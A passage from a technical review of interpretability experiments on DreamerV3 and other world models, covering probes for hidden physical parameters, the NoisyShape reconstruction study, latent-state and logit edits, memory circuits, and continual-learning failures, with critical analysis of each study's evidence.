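Within the training range, the agent with hidden motor strength did almost as well as the one that was given it. This doesn't show that DreamerV3 had inferred the value, because the agent trained only on the standard strength did just as well. Within this range, controlling the walker evidently doesn't require knowing the motor strength. *Prototypical context-aware dynamics generalization for high-dimensional model-based reinforcement learning* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2022) varied masses and joint damping in eight tasks. It added a module to Dreamer meant to extract features shared by a whole episode, which raised average return on unseen values by 13.2%. That result also doesn't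 show what the original latent state contained.

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, argue that DreamerV3's *h* is slow to encode unseen physical constants such as gravity because its limited space must also hold positions, velocities and noise. Their theorem guarantees only that *h* in their modified model holds at least nearly as much information about the constant as the original *h*. That doesn't establish their claim, because it would also be true if the original *h* encoded the constant very well.

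The DALI agent summarises recent observations and actions in a separate vector of eight numbers and passes it to DreamerV3's encoder. DALI and plain DreamerV3 were both trained on the ball-in-cup task with gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 m/s² and varying string lengths. With images as input, both scored above 0.9 within the training range. Outside that range, DALI scored 0.27 and DreamerV3 about 0.14.

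Röder and colleagues then changed the vector to see what it encoded. They picked the number whose change was easiest to detect in imagined rollouts, raised it by one standard deviation and let the imagined ball swing without any motor action. The ball swung faster and in a smaller arc, as it would with stronger gravity and a shorter string. It makes sense that one number affects both, since the period of a small swing is

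$$
T=2\pi\sqrt{L/g},
$$

which depends only on the ratio of string length $L$ to gravity $g$. This is better evidence than a return, because it links an internal number to predicted motion. The physical interpretation comes from a few example rollouts, however, and the number belongs to DALI's added vector, so the test doesn't reveal what *h* and *z* would hold without it.

### Friction in imagined walking

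A model that has inferred the friction of the ground should imagine different walking on ice and on rubber. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested this with DreamerV3 on the walker. They trained a model with a new friction multiplier between 0.1 and 1.7 in every episode, and the agent learned to walk well across the whole range. For rollouts of 64 steps, they measured how far the body's vertical motion departed from constant velocity at each step, as it does when a foot hits the ground:

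$$
E=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\hat x_{t+1}-\mathrm{kin}(\hat x_t)\big\|^2 .
$$

Here $\hat x_t$ contains the body's height and vertical speed, and $\mathrm{kin}$ continues the motion at the same speed. In the simulator, $E$ fell by about 28% from the lowest friction to the highest, with a slope of −0.114 on logarithmic axes (95% interval −0.201 to −0.024). In imagined rollouts, the slope was −0.026 (−0.123 to 0.076), which is consistent with no response to friction. Adding noise to the joint positions did change the imagined motion, so the measure can detect some changes.

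This experiment is too weak to support Schäfer and colleagues' conclusion that the model continues movements without representing the forces behind them. The interval for the difference between the two slopes includes zero, so the model might respond to friction about as much as the simulator does. Each rollout also began after only five observations, or 125 milliseconds, which is less than one stride. If no foot slipped in that time, even a perfect belief about friction would still be nearly as broad as at the start, and an average over rollouts would correctly look the same on every surface. Schäfer and colleagues propose repeating the test with up to 64 observed steps. A probe for friction on the same latent states would then show whether a flat response arises because the model never inferred the friction or because it inferred it but didn't use it in its predictions.

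## NoisyShape: what image reconstruction puts into the latent state

The reconstruction loss favours large areas, so a variable can be visible in every frame and still be missing from the latent state. According to *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024), this loss probably helps the latent state retain what the agent needs when the images contain mostly relevant information, but it can hinder this when they don't.

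*StarWM*, a paper from September 2026, tested this on DreamerV3 with an object that jumps to a random place at every step. The latent state contained the object's position, which is useless for predicting the next frame. But after 15 imagined steps, the latent state had lost the object's shape, which follows fixed rules.

### What a small ball adds to the loss

The reconstruction loss for one frame is half the squared error, summed over all pixels. DreamerV2 receives Atari frames as 64 by 64 greyscale images, or 4,096 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the decoder leaves out a white ball of four pixels on a black background, the loss rises by ½ × 4 × 1² = 2 nats. An error of about 3% in each of the other 4,092 pixels, or about 8 of 256 grey levels, adds just as much. A player would hardly notice the change in the background but couldn't play without the ball.

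Whether the ball is worth encoding also depends on the KL term, which DreamerV2 weights at 0.1 for Atari. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places, encoding its position adds 0.1 × ln 1000 ≈ 0.69 nats to the loss. This is worthwhile for a four-pixel ball, because encoding it can reduce the reconstruction loss by up to 2 nats. But the ball in Video Pinball covers one pixel, so encoding it reduces the reconstruction loss by at most 0.5 nats, less than the KL term adds. This supports Hafner and colleagues' suspicion that reconstruction gave DreamerV2 too weak a signal in that game, although nobody seems to have checked it with a probe.

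If the model could already predict the ball's position to within three pixels, encoding the position would add only 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ 0.11 to the loss and would be worthwhile. But the model can't learn how the ball moves without first encoding its position. A one-pixel ball may therefore stay out of the latent state even though a model that tracked it would have a lower loss.

Small balls also cause trouble in Pong. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze DreamerV3's world model and let a separately trained policy play inside it. In the rollouts they show, the ball disappears. They then added a loss for the ball alone,

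$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ball}}=\frac{\sum_p m_p\,(o_p-\hat o_p)^2}{\max\left(1,\sum_p m_p\right)},
$$

where $o_p$ and $\hat o_p$ are the true and predicted values of pixel $p$, and $m_p$ is 1 for the ball's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the area gives a small ball the same weight as a large one. Lu and colleagues trained three models with this loss and three without it on the same recordings, then trained new policies entirely on the images these models generated. In the real game, the average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4, on a scale from −21 to 21. The policies saw only decoded images, so the scores don't show whether the ball had been missing from the latent state or just from the picture.

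### The NoisyShape experiment

In the NoisyShape environment, a coloured circle, triangle, square or pentagon appears on a 64 by 64 image. Two of the four actions move its colour forwards or backwards through red, green, blue and black. The other two make it grow or shrink. When a large object grows further, it turns into a small version of the next shape, which gives a cycle of 12 combinations of shape and size. The starting values and the actions therefore fully determine colour, shape and size.

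At every step, the environment also moves the object to a new random position and picks a new background from 6,208 frames of natural video. The reward is random noise, so it can't direct the model towards the object, which covers between 1% and 21% of the image. An ideal model would use each action to update colour, shape and size. It wouldn't need to store the position or the background for later steps, although reconstructing the current frame requires both.

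The researchers tested three-layer probes on latent states inferred from images and on states after 15 imagined steps with random actions. The table shows averages over three training runs. StarWM is also the name of the rival model the paper proposes.

| | DreamerV3, encoding | DreamerV3, 15 imagined steps | StarWM, encoding | StarWM, 15 imagined steps | Fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
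| Size | 98.9% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Shape | 69.4% | 29.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 25% |
| Position, typical error | 5 pixels | – | 16 pixels | – | 17 pixels |

The paper reports position error as a squared error, with the image width as the unit. DreamerV3's error is 0.006, while always guessing the centre gives 0.071, so the R² is about 0.92. The latent state clearly contains the position, though less exactly than the paper's description of "near-zero" error suggests. There is no position score for the imagined steps because the position is random and nothing in the latent state could predict it.

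A fixed guess is too weak a baseline for the imagined shape. Growing and shrinking often cancel out, so predicting that the starting shape is unchanged after 15 actions would be right 40% of the time. If the starting shape were correct in only 69% of cases, as it was for DreamerV3, that prediction would be right about 34% of the time. DreamerV3 scored lower, at 29%, so its rollouts do not preserve even the starting shape.

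Colour and size differ from shape. A model that ignored the actions would predict both no better than a fixed guess after 15 steps, so DreamerV3 must have followed nearly all the colour changes and most of the size changes. It evidently learned the cycle from small to medium to large without keeping track of which shape was growing. However, the size score varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The high colour score also makes it unlikely that the shape probe failed only because imagined latent states differ from those it was trained on.

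### Why the position is encoded and the shape fades

The loss easily explains why the latent state encodes position. A medium circle covers 417 pixels. If its colour differs from the background by 0.5 in each of the three colour channels, leaving it out adds ½ × 417 × 3 × 0.25 ≈ 156 nats to the reconstruction loss. Specifying one of 64 positions adds only ln 64 ≈ 4.2 nats of KL divergence, even at full weight. The model incurs this KL in every frame because it can't predict the next position, but it is still far smaller than the reconstruction loss it avoids.

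Shape affects fewer pixels than size or colour. A medium circle and a pentagon of the same radius differ by about 100 pixels along the rim, or 2.5% of the image. Shrinking the circle from medium to small changes 288 pixels, and recolouring it changes all 417 of its pixels. DreamerV3's scores follow the same order. The benefit of a correct outline also depends on drawing it in the right place. Moving the circle by five pixels, the probe's typical error, makes about 230 pixels wrong, more than twice as many as drawing the wrong shape.

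Still, an ideal model would encode the shape, because 100 pixels are worth about 38 nats in the same example and naming one of four shapes costs at most 1.4. The loss makes shape a low priority but doesn't make it worthless. Limited capacity probably matters as well. One sample of *z* can hold at most 160 bits, or about 111 nats, and a detailed video frame could use all of it. Simpler versions of the environment help to separate the causes:

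| Position | Background | Shape, encoding | Shape, 15 imagined steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | plain | 100% | 100% |
| Random | white | 99.9% | 67.6% |
| Random | random video frames | 69.4% | 29.0% |
| Random | video played in order | 78.0% | 27.0% |

DreamerV3 can therefore learn the rules for shape. With a white background, a random position hardly affects the encoding but makes the imagined rollouts worse. Adding the video background lowers the score at encoding too.

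A likely reason for the damage during imagination is that the posterior can recover the shape from a new image at every training step, so *h* doesn't have to keep it. Forgetting the shape adds at most ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats per step to the KL divergence, while the random position and background may add tens of nats that no prior could predict. The penalty for forgetting the shape is therefore a small part of a large, noisy loss. In Memory Maze, too, the standard loss did little to make the model remember objects out of view.

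The 69% at encoding also suggests that the model's memory is weak. The shape usually stays the same for several steps, so a model that combined a few uncertain views with the actions would identify it more reliably than it could from one image.

### Predictable motion

In another variant, the object moved in a straight line and bounced off the edges, so its position was predictable. DreamerV3's typical error was 1.1 pixels at encoding and 3.7 pixels after 15 imagined steps, compared with about 23 pixels for a fixed guess. StarWM's errors were 1.8 and 7.8 pixels. DreamerV3 can thus track an object's position over imagined steps when the motion follows a rule, and here it did so more accurately than StarWM, which was designed to improve on it.

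The backgrounds in this variant came from only 20 frames of a single video, shown in random order. The lower error at encoding may be due to these easier backgrounds, not the regular motion. With so few frames, the researchers could also train a probe to identify the current background frame. The probe was right 82% of the time on DreamerV3's latent state, even though knowing the current frame doesn't help predict the next one. On the StarWM model's latent state, it was right 5% of the time, the same as chance.

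### The rival model's advantage

NoisyShape suits StarWM, the method that the paper proposes, because everything worth remembering in NoisyShape is under the agent's control and the rest is noise. StarWM adds an attention module to DreamerV3 that selects parts of the image, and only those parts enter the RSSM. The module learns mainly by predicting which action was taken from the change between two frames, so it favours what the agent controls. A second path helps to reconstruct the rest of the image, and the model drops this path during imagination.

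Reconstruction gave DreamerV3 an uneven latent state, but a more informative one than R2-Dreamer's, so the results don't show that reconstruction is harmful in itself. R2-Dreamer replaces DreamerV3's decoder with a loss that ties the latent state to the encoder's output. Probes of R2-Dreamer's latent state identified shape only 38% of the time and size 75% of the time at encoding. After 15 imagined steps, even colour accuracy had fallen to 71%.

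Removing the position from the latent state didn't help it encode the shape either. With only the second reconstruction path added to DreamerV3, the position error rose almost to the level of a fixed guess, but the shape score fell to 40%. The second path could probably reconstruct both the object and the background, so reconstruction depended less on the RSSM encoding them.

A filter can also discard something the agent needs. In the Reacher task, the arm has to touch a disc that it can't move. With video playing in the background, DreamerV3 scored 881 and StarWM scored 391. A version that also used the reward to guide attention scored 789. With random video frames, DreamerV3 scored 450 and StarWM scored 690.

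Other comparisons similarly disagree about whether reconstruction helps. Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, found that visual distractions can make Dreamer miss elements needed for the task. Their model, trained to predict values and past actions instead of images, achieved Atari results comparable to DreamerV3's. But Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, found that DreamerV3 generally did better than two versions without reconstruction when agents explored without a task before being tested on one. Their images came from standard tasks without added video, where more of each frame is likely to be relevant.

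### Smaller and fainter objects

A scene with two objects tests the effect of area more directly, because the same latent state has limited room for both. The researchers placed a large and a small shape over random video frames. DreamerV3's probe identified the small object's shape 40% of the time at encoding and no better than chance during imagination. The accuracy of StarWM's probe fell from about 99% to about 92%.

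The loss depends on the squared colour difference as well as the area, so halving an object's contrast reduces the loss from leaving it out to about a quarter, if its area stays the same. In another test, the researchers replaced the object's colour with one of four textures from the background videos. DreamerV3's probe identified the texture 99.7% of the time. When they made the object half transparent and softened its edges, this fell to 52%, and to 25% after 15 imagined steps. The position error rose from 0.010 to 0.041.

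An object's small size seems to matter most when the scene also contains something larger and less predictable. When the researchers shrank the cheetah and walker to a quarter of their usual area, DreamerV3's returns stayed about the same on a clean background but fell with video backgrounds. *Masked World Models for Visual Control* (Seo, Hafner and colleagues) describes a related difficulty with robots that handle small objects, and attributes it to training one model for both vision and dynamics.

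### What the decoder's weights can supply

A sharp reconstruction doesn't show that everything in the picture was in the latent state. If the floor looks the same in every training image, the decoder can store it in its weights and draw it whatever the latent state contains. In information-theoretic terms, a constant $c$ has no entropy, so

$$
I(c;\,h_t,z_t)\le H(c)=0 .
$$

A probe is no help here, because one that always gives the same answer is always right.

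The information needed to reconstruct an image can also be split between the weights and the latent state. In the variant with 20 backgrounds, the decoder could store all 20 pictures, and the latent state would then need only an index from 1 to 20, which takes ln 20 ≈ 3 nats. The probe's 82% therefore shows that the latent state usually contained enough to tell the pictures apart, but not that it contained their details. Crafter's inventory digits may work the same way, with the weights storing the shape of each digit and the latent state storing which digit to draw.

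StarWM's decoder receives the attention map, which marks where the object is, as well as the latent state. The reconstruction can therefore show the object in the right place even though the probe finds almost no trace of its position in the latent state. The researchers confirmed this by combining parts from two frames, and the object appeared wherever the attention map marked it. DreamerV3's decoder has no such input, so anything in its reconstruction that the latent state doesn't supply must come from the weights.

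Swapping latent states would separate the two sources in DreamerV3. The experimenter decodes a latent state and compares the picture with its own frame, then decodes a latent state from another episode and compares that picture with the same frame. Each part of the image gets its own error:

| Error with its own latent state | Error with another episode's latent state | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
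| low | equally low | constant stored in the decoder's weights |
| low | high | latent state selects or describes this part |
| high | equally high | the reconstruction doesn't capture this part |

In cart-and-pole, the floor should match in both comparisons, while the cart and pole should match only with their own latent state. In the last row, the latent state might still contain the information in a form the decoder doesn't use. A probe could check whether it does.

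The swap can mislead when two things always change together. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated desk where pressing a green button turns on a small light. If the latent state encoded the button but not the light, the decoder could still draw the light correctly, and it would draw the light wrong after a swap. To test whether the light is represented separately, the experimenter would have to switch it on without pressing the button and feed the new images to the frozen model. If the reconstructed light stays off, the decoder has been inferring it from the button. The same test works for constants. If the experimenter repaints the floor and the reconstruction still shows the old colour, that colour must come from the weights.

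*Denoised MDPs* uses a simpler form of the swap. The model's latent state has one part for relevant information and another for noise, and Wang and colleagues decode each part while holding the other constant. The images decoded from the relevant part still contain a background, but it doesn't move. Wang and colleagues advise readers to look at what changes between frames, because the model's latent dynamics hardly represent anything static.

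### Joint positions on a cluttered desk

The same study comes closest to a test of body state under visual distraction. In RoboDesk, a simulated desk environment, a robot arm sits in front of a television playing natural videos, while the lights flicker and the camera shakes. Wang and colleagues took the image encoders of several trained models, including Dreamer, added a three-layer network and trained it on between 5,000 and 150,000 labelled images to predict the arm's nine joint positions. The encoder from their own model led to lower errors than Dreamer's, but they plotted the errors without giving numerical values.

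Unlike the NoisyShape probe, this test also trained the encoder. A lower error therefore shows that one encoder was a better starting point for learning joint positions, not how much information about them Dreamer's latent state contained before that training. The test also bypassed the recurrent memory. A frozen probe on *h* and *z* might have recovered the joint positions without any further training of the encoder. There seem to be no published R² values for joint positions in a frozen Dreamer latent state under distractors.

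Over three DeepMind Control tasks, video backgrounds lowered Dreamer's average return from 849 to 228, and that of the model from *Denoised MDPs* from 801 to 598. These returns don't show whether Dreamer failed to encode the body or encoded it along with so much background that its imagined rollouts became useless for training. DreamerV3's results on NoisyShape show that the second explanation is possible, since it encoded size almost perfectly and still lost some of that information within 15 imagined steps.

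## Whether the agent uses the state that a probe can read

In NoisyShape, DreamerV3's latent state held the object's position because the decoder needed it, although the position was useless for predicting the next frame. A successful probe shows that the latent state contains a variable, but not which part of the agent uses it.

*Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that DreamerV3's actor (the policy network) and critic (the value network) receive the same latent state as the decoder. But each network has its own weights and can ignore parts of that state. If the latent state has 1,536 coordinates and the actor's first layer has 512 units, the latent state can shift in at least 1,024 independent directions without affecting the actor. A probe could read a pole's velocity entirely from those directions. Reward doesn't show whether the agent uses the state that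 a probe can read, since DreamerV3 earned high rewards on CartPole with inaccurate rollouts.

### Shifting the latent state along a probe's direction

To test whether the agent uses a variable, an experimenter can change it in the latent state and see what follows. If a linear probe reads $\hat s = w^\top x + b$ from the latent state $x$, the smallest change that raises the reading by $\Delta$ is

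$$
x' = x + \Delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}.
$$

If the probe reads a cart's position and $\Delta$ is 20 centimetres, the imagined cart should continue from a point 20 centimetres further along, and the actor should choose the force it would choose for a cart there. The change in the probe's own reading is not evidence that the agent uses the position, because the reading changes by construction.

Even if a probe is perfect, its direction can be the wrong one to shift the latent state along. Suppose one coordinate holds $s+n$ and another holds $n$, where $s$ is the cart's position and $n$ is the brightness of the background. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so $w=(1,-1)$. Shifting along $w$ to raise the probe's reading by 1 adds 0.5 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.5 from the second, which also darkens the background. A shift of $(1,0)$ changes only the cart's position.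 For a least-squares probe, the direction in which latent states vary with $s$ on average is $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the latent states. If $s$ and $n$ are independent and equally variable, $\Sigma w$ points along $(1,0)$ in this example.

An experiment therefore needs to check that other variables stay the same, and that a random shift of the same length doesn't have the same effect. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, applied checks like these to a 192-unit recurrent model that predicts the motion of two colliding discs from noisy measurements. They changed one disc's velocity by editing the hidden state once within a four-dimensional subspace, then let the model run for 12 steps without correction. The rollouts followed the simulator's path for the new velocity closely enough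 to meet criteria set in advance. Edits to position failed the checks for side effects.

Liu and Chen found their four directions by comparing hidden states with and without the changed velocity, which avoids the problem with $w$. But they had trained the model on trajectories with sudden velocity changes. DreamerV3 is not trained on such trajectories, so its latent state may be harder to edit cleanly.

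### Probes and shifts in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used both probes and shifts on two world models that are not RSSMs, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS converts each frame into 16 codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. Zhang took the true positions from the Atari console's memory for 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. The table gives R² for Breakout at each model's best layer.

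| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| Raw pixels, linear probe | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Shuffled targets | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |

Zhang concludes that both models encode the game state approximately linearly. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes was at most 0.06 for IRIS but reached 0.10 for DIAMOND. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.91, so the conclusion depends on which layer is probed. In Pong, the gaps were at most 0.03.

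The paddle scores are weak evidence about the world models, because a linear probe does as well on the raw pixels. The ball scores are more informative, but the raw-pixel baseline looks too weak. A probe trained on shuffled targets would score about 0 if the penalty on its weights were strong enough. Its score of −0.51 indicates overfitting, which would be even worse for raw pixels, since a colour frame has 12,288 values and each probe was trained on only 8,000 frames.

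Zhang intervened on IRIS by shifting the hidden states in one layer by a distance $\alpha$ along each probe's direction, then measured the KL divergence between the predicted next codes with and without the shift. In Breakout, the correlation between this divergence and the size of the shift was about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that IRIS uses these variables.

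A correlation this high is what almost any direction would produce. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the distance,

$$
\mathrm{KL}(\alpha)\approx c\,\alpha^2,
$$

and if the shifts are spread evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4\approx0.97$. The constant $c$, which measures how strongly the model responds, cancels out. The approximation should hold here because the divergences were tiny, at most 0.033 nats for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball at a shift of 40.

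Shifting the latent state along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifting it along the ball's. The test didn't include random directions for comparison, so we can't tell whether even the paddle's effect is unusually large. It also measured only how much the predictions changed, so a shift that should move the ball to the right would have counted equally if the ball had moved left or disappeared.

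### Editing DreamerV3's categorical state

Zhang's shift can't simply be added to DreamerV3's *z*, because adding fractions to its ones and zeros would give a vector that the model never produced in training. If the prediction then went wrong, the unusual input might be the only reason.

The experimenter can instead edit the logits, the numbers from which the model computes the class probabilities, and let the model sample as usual. To separate the effect of the edit from chance, the edited and unedited rollouts should use the same random numbers. One way to sample a class is

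$$
k^*=\arg\max_k\,(\ell_k+g_k),
$$

where $\ell_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $g_k$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Suppose a class has a probability of 10% and the edit raises its logit by 1, which increases the probability to 23%. With the same noise, the sampled class changes in 13% of cases. If this is the only edit, the two rollouts are identical in the other 87%, so the experimenter has to average over many samples before concluding that an edit does nothing.

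Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, edited DreamerV3's logits in this way. They showed the model 64 real frames, let it imagine four steps, edited the prior's logits once at the next step and let it imagine eight more. They ran the test on Crafter, the cart and pole, and CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. They scored how well the decoded images matched the real frames, comparing the types of map cells in Crafter, the body's outline (by overlap) for the cart and pole, and the terrain in CoinRun.

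Two of the edits used linear probes for features of the image, such as the centre and tilt of the cart and pole. The "inverse probe" extends the formula for the smallest shift to several variables at once. The "normalised probe" scales each probe's direction to length one, then combines them. A third edit, LoReFT, is a small network trained to make the edited image match the real one. For comparison, Yao and colleagues also replaced the prior's logits with the posterior's, which are computed from the real image. The table shows the average improvement over the eight later steps, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

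| Edit | Crafter | Cart and pole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probe | 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.05) | −0.07 (−0.20 to 0.07) |
| Normalised probe | 0.32 (−0.12 to 0.76) | 0.54 (0.19 to 0.88) | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) |
| LoReFT | −0.12 (−0.41 to 0.15) | 3.22 (2.81 to 3.63) | 0.30 (0.07 to 0.62) |
| Posterior's logits | 1.24 (0.75 to 1.78) | 0.92 (0.64 to 1.20) | 1.20 (0.76 to 1.77) |

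The inverse probe had no clear effect on any task. DreamerV3 may still use the cart's position, because the posterior's logits improved later predictions on all three tasks. On the cart and pole, the inverse probe's edits were also very short, averaging 1.2 in length compared with 22 for LoReFT. The predictions probably had few errors to correct, since even the information in the real image raised the score by less than a point.

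The normalised probe had a small effect on two tasks, while random shifts of the same length had almost none. This is some evidence that DreamerV3's predictions depend on the directions the probes read.

On the cart and pole, LoReFT improved the prediction more than any other edit, by 3.22 points. As a control, Yao and colleagues also ran each fitted edit with the predicted image's existing features as the target, and LoReFT's improvement was again 3.22 points. It evidently corrected some regular error in this model's forecasts, regardless of the target position. A better prediction after an edit therefore doesn't show that the edit moved the intended variable.

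These tests depend on what the decoder renders, so they can't show whether the model uses velocity or anything out of view. Yao and colleagues had planned to include Breakout, but their detector found the ball in none of DreamerV3's 1,992 predicted frames, compared with 86% of DIAMOND's. Small balls had also vanished from DreamerV3's rollouts in Pong.

They then tested which part of the latent state carries an edit forward. One step after the edit, they reset either *h* or *z* to its value in the unedited rollout and measured the remaining effect at steps 9 to 24. Most of the effect survived when they reset *z*, because the edited $z_t$ had already gone into $h_{t+1}$. It disappeared when they reset *h*, even though the edited rollout's $z_{t+1}$ could still have passed the change on to $h_{t+2}$. Editing *h* is therefore probably the better way to make a lasting change, and *h* is also easier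 to shift because it is real-valued.

### A test of the actor

No published study seems to have shifted a simulator variable in the latent state of an unmodified Dreamer agent and measured the actor's response. Röder and colleagues came close with DALI, but they shifted a number in a vector they had added to the agent, and they looked at the imagined motion of a ball rather than the actor's response.

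The simulator makes a direct test possible. On the cart-and-pole task, an experimenter could prepare two short histories that end with the same image, one with the pole swinging left and one with it swinging right. After the frozen model has processed both, the actor chooses a force $a_L$ for the first and $a_R$ for the second. The experimenter then shifts the first *h* so that a velocity probe gives the second history's reading, recomputes *z* from the edited *h* and the image, and records the new force $a'$. The share of the real difference that the edit reproduces is

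$$
\rho=\frac{a'-a_L}{a_R-a_L}.
$$

If the actor pushes with −0.6 and +0.6 in the two histories and the edit changes −0.6 to +0.3, the share is 0.75. Random shifts of the same length should give a share near 0. Replacing all of the first *h* with the second should give 1, which checks that the procedure works. If the edit changes the imagined motion but not the force, the world model uses the velocity encoded in that direction but the actor doesn't.

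The experimenter has to record the force immediately, because in a real episode the next image shows the true motion and the posterior starts to correct the edit.

### Small circuits for memory

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* starts from the agent's behaviour and looks for the weights it depends on, so no probe is needed. The researchers extracted DreamerV3's small memory subnetworks, or circuits, with a differentiable method, and found that its memory representations are sparse. Methods of this kind typically give every weight $\theta_i$ a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and train only the masks:

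$$
\min_m\; \mathcal{L}(m\odot\theta)+\lambda\sum_i m_i .
$$

The first term preserves the behaviour, and the second pushes masks towards 0, the value at which a mask removes its weight. The smallest circuit, with 0.16% of the parameters, would have 16,000 weights in a model with 10 million parameters.

This is stronger evidence of use than a probe score, because the agent still does the task after everything outside the circuit is removed. However, searching for a mask is a form of training. Choosing 16,000 weights out of 10 million can encode about 170,000 bits, so the mask might add some of the skill instead of uncovering it. The study also found that circuits emerge early and that applying them as masks improves undertrained models. Perhaps the right circuit was already there and the other weights interfered with it, or perhaps the mask added skill the model had not yet learned. Fitting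 masks to a network with random weights would show how much the search can achieve without a trained model.

The researchers also used the circuits to edit the trained model, with gradients that changed the agent's behaviour. The edits succeeded 90% of the time on average, so the behaviour depends on the edited weights.

We can find a circuit without knowing which simulator variable it handles. In a task where the agent sees a cue and later has to turn, the memory could hold the cue's colour or just "turn left". Probes could help identify the variable. If the masked model still performs as well as the full model, but a probe can no longer read a variable it could read before masking, the task doesn't require that variable in a readable form. Variables that remain readable would be good candidates for the kind of shift described above.

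### An actor that forgets while the world model remembers

The clearest case of a Dreamer agent failing to use what its world model contains comes from training on several tasks in turn. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four tasks in MiniGrid, small grid worlds that the agent sees through partial images. The agent acted only in the current task, but the world model kept training on stored experience from all of them. The world model had 17 million parameters and the actor had 1.8 million. Nijjer used three random seeds and counted a task as retained if the final return was at least 0.6.

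All three agents failed on the same task, SimpleCrossing, in which the agent has to get past walls through gaps. They retained the other three. Nijjer then tested each component on the old tasks:

| Component | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | final return on SimpleCrossing | 0.35, 0.51, 0.25 |
| Reward head | share of its original discrimination on SimpleCrossing | 0.99, 1.06, 1.01 |
| Continuation head | discrimination at true episode endings | 0.95 to 1.0 |
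| Critic | mean value on old-task states | rose from 0.84 to 0.91 |

The reward head's discrimination is its average predicted reward at successful steps minus its average prediction at steps without reward. It was 0.87 even on episodes played by the deteriorated actor, and the head predicted no false rewards when that actor failed.

The critic's result is harder to interpret as memory. A critic should estimate the return of the *current* policy, so if the actor now fails more often, an accurate critic should usually give lower values. The increase may reflect optimism, which Nijjer lists as one possible reason the actor didn't recover.

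To test whether the world model still contained enough to restore the skill, Nijjer froze it and retrained only the actor on imagined rollouts, with no new steps in the environment. With DreamerV3's usual reinforcement learning, none of the three actors recovered. One reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, one collapsed to zero and the third never got above 0.57. Nijjer also tried using the reward and value heads to select the best quarter of the actor's own imagined rollouts, then training the actor to copy the actions in them. This raised the returns from 0.38, 0.66 and 0.66 to 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85.

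Two of those starting returns are already above 0.6, so "forgets" is a little strong for these agents. Their behaviour seems to have become unreliable, and only one had clearly lost the skill at the start. Still, the same frozen model supported much better play than the actor had produced. The model contained the information needed, but the usual training had failed to turn it into reliable actions.

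The study tested predictions of reward, value and termination, but did not probe for simulator variables such as the player's position or the location of the gaps. The reward head could score perfectly even if the model had lost much of this information, because the current image may show that the player has reached the goal. The recovery is better evidence that the model kept it, since useful imagined rollouts have to predict movement through the gaps roughly correctly. Probes for the player and the walls after each training phase would show how much of the map the model retained.

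The experimenter would have to retrain those probes after each phase. When Nijjer froze a successful actor and kept training the world model on a second task, the return on the first task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07. The latent coordinates had changed so much that the old actor could no longer use them, and an old probe would fail for the same reason. The prediction heads in the four-task runs adapted to such changes because they trained along with the world model.

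Probe readings of an imagined rollout should also stop where the continuation head predicts the end of the episode. A probe would still produce positions after that point, but the latent states there no longer correspond to anything in training. In LavaGap, the task with the shortest episodes, 99.7% of the rollouts ended before their 15 steps were up, for example because the player had walked into lava. Nijjer's first scoring rule kept counting the critic's values after the end, and as a result the player had died in 10% to 38% of the rollouts it chose for copying.

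All this holds only while the agent keeps its old data. Without stored experience, returns on the first of two tasks fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27, and the world model's representations of that task were overwritten. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the same loss with an agent that learns to move around one room after another. With naive training, its world model no longer covers the earlier rooms. A probe would then fail because the information was no longer in the model.
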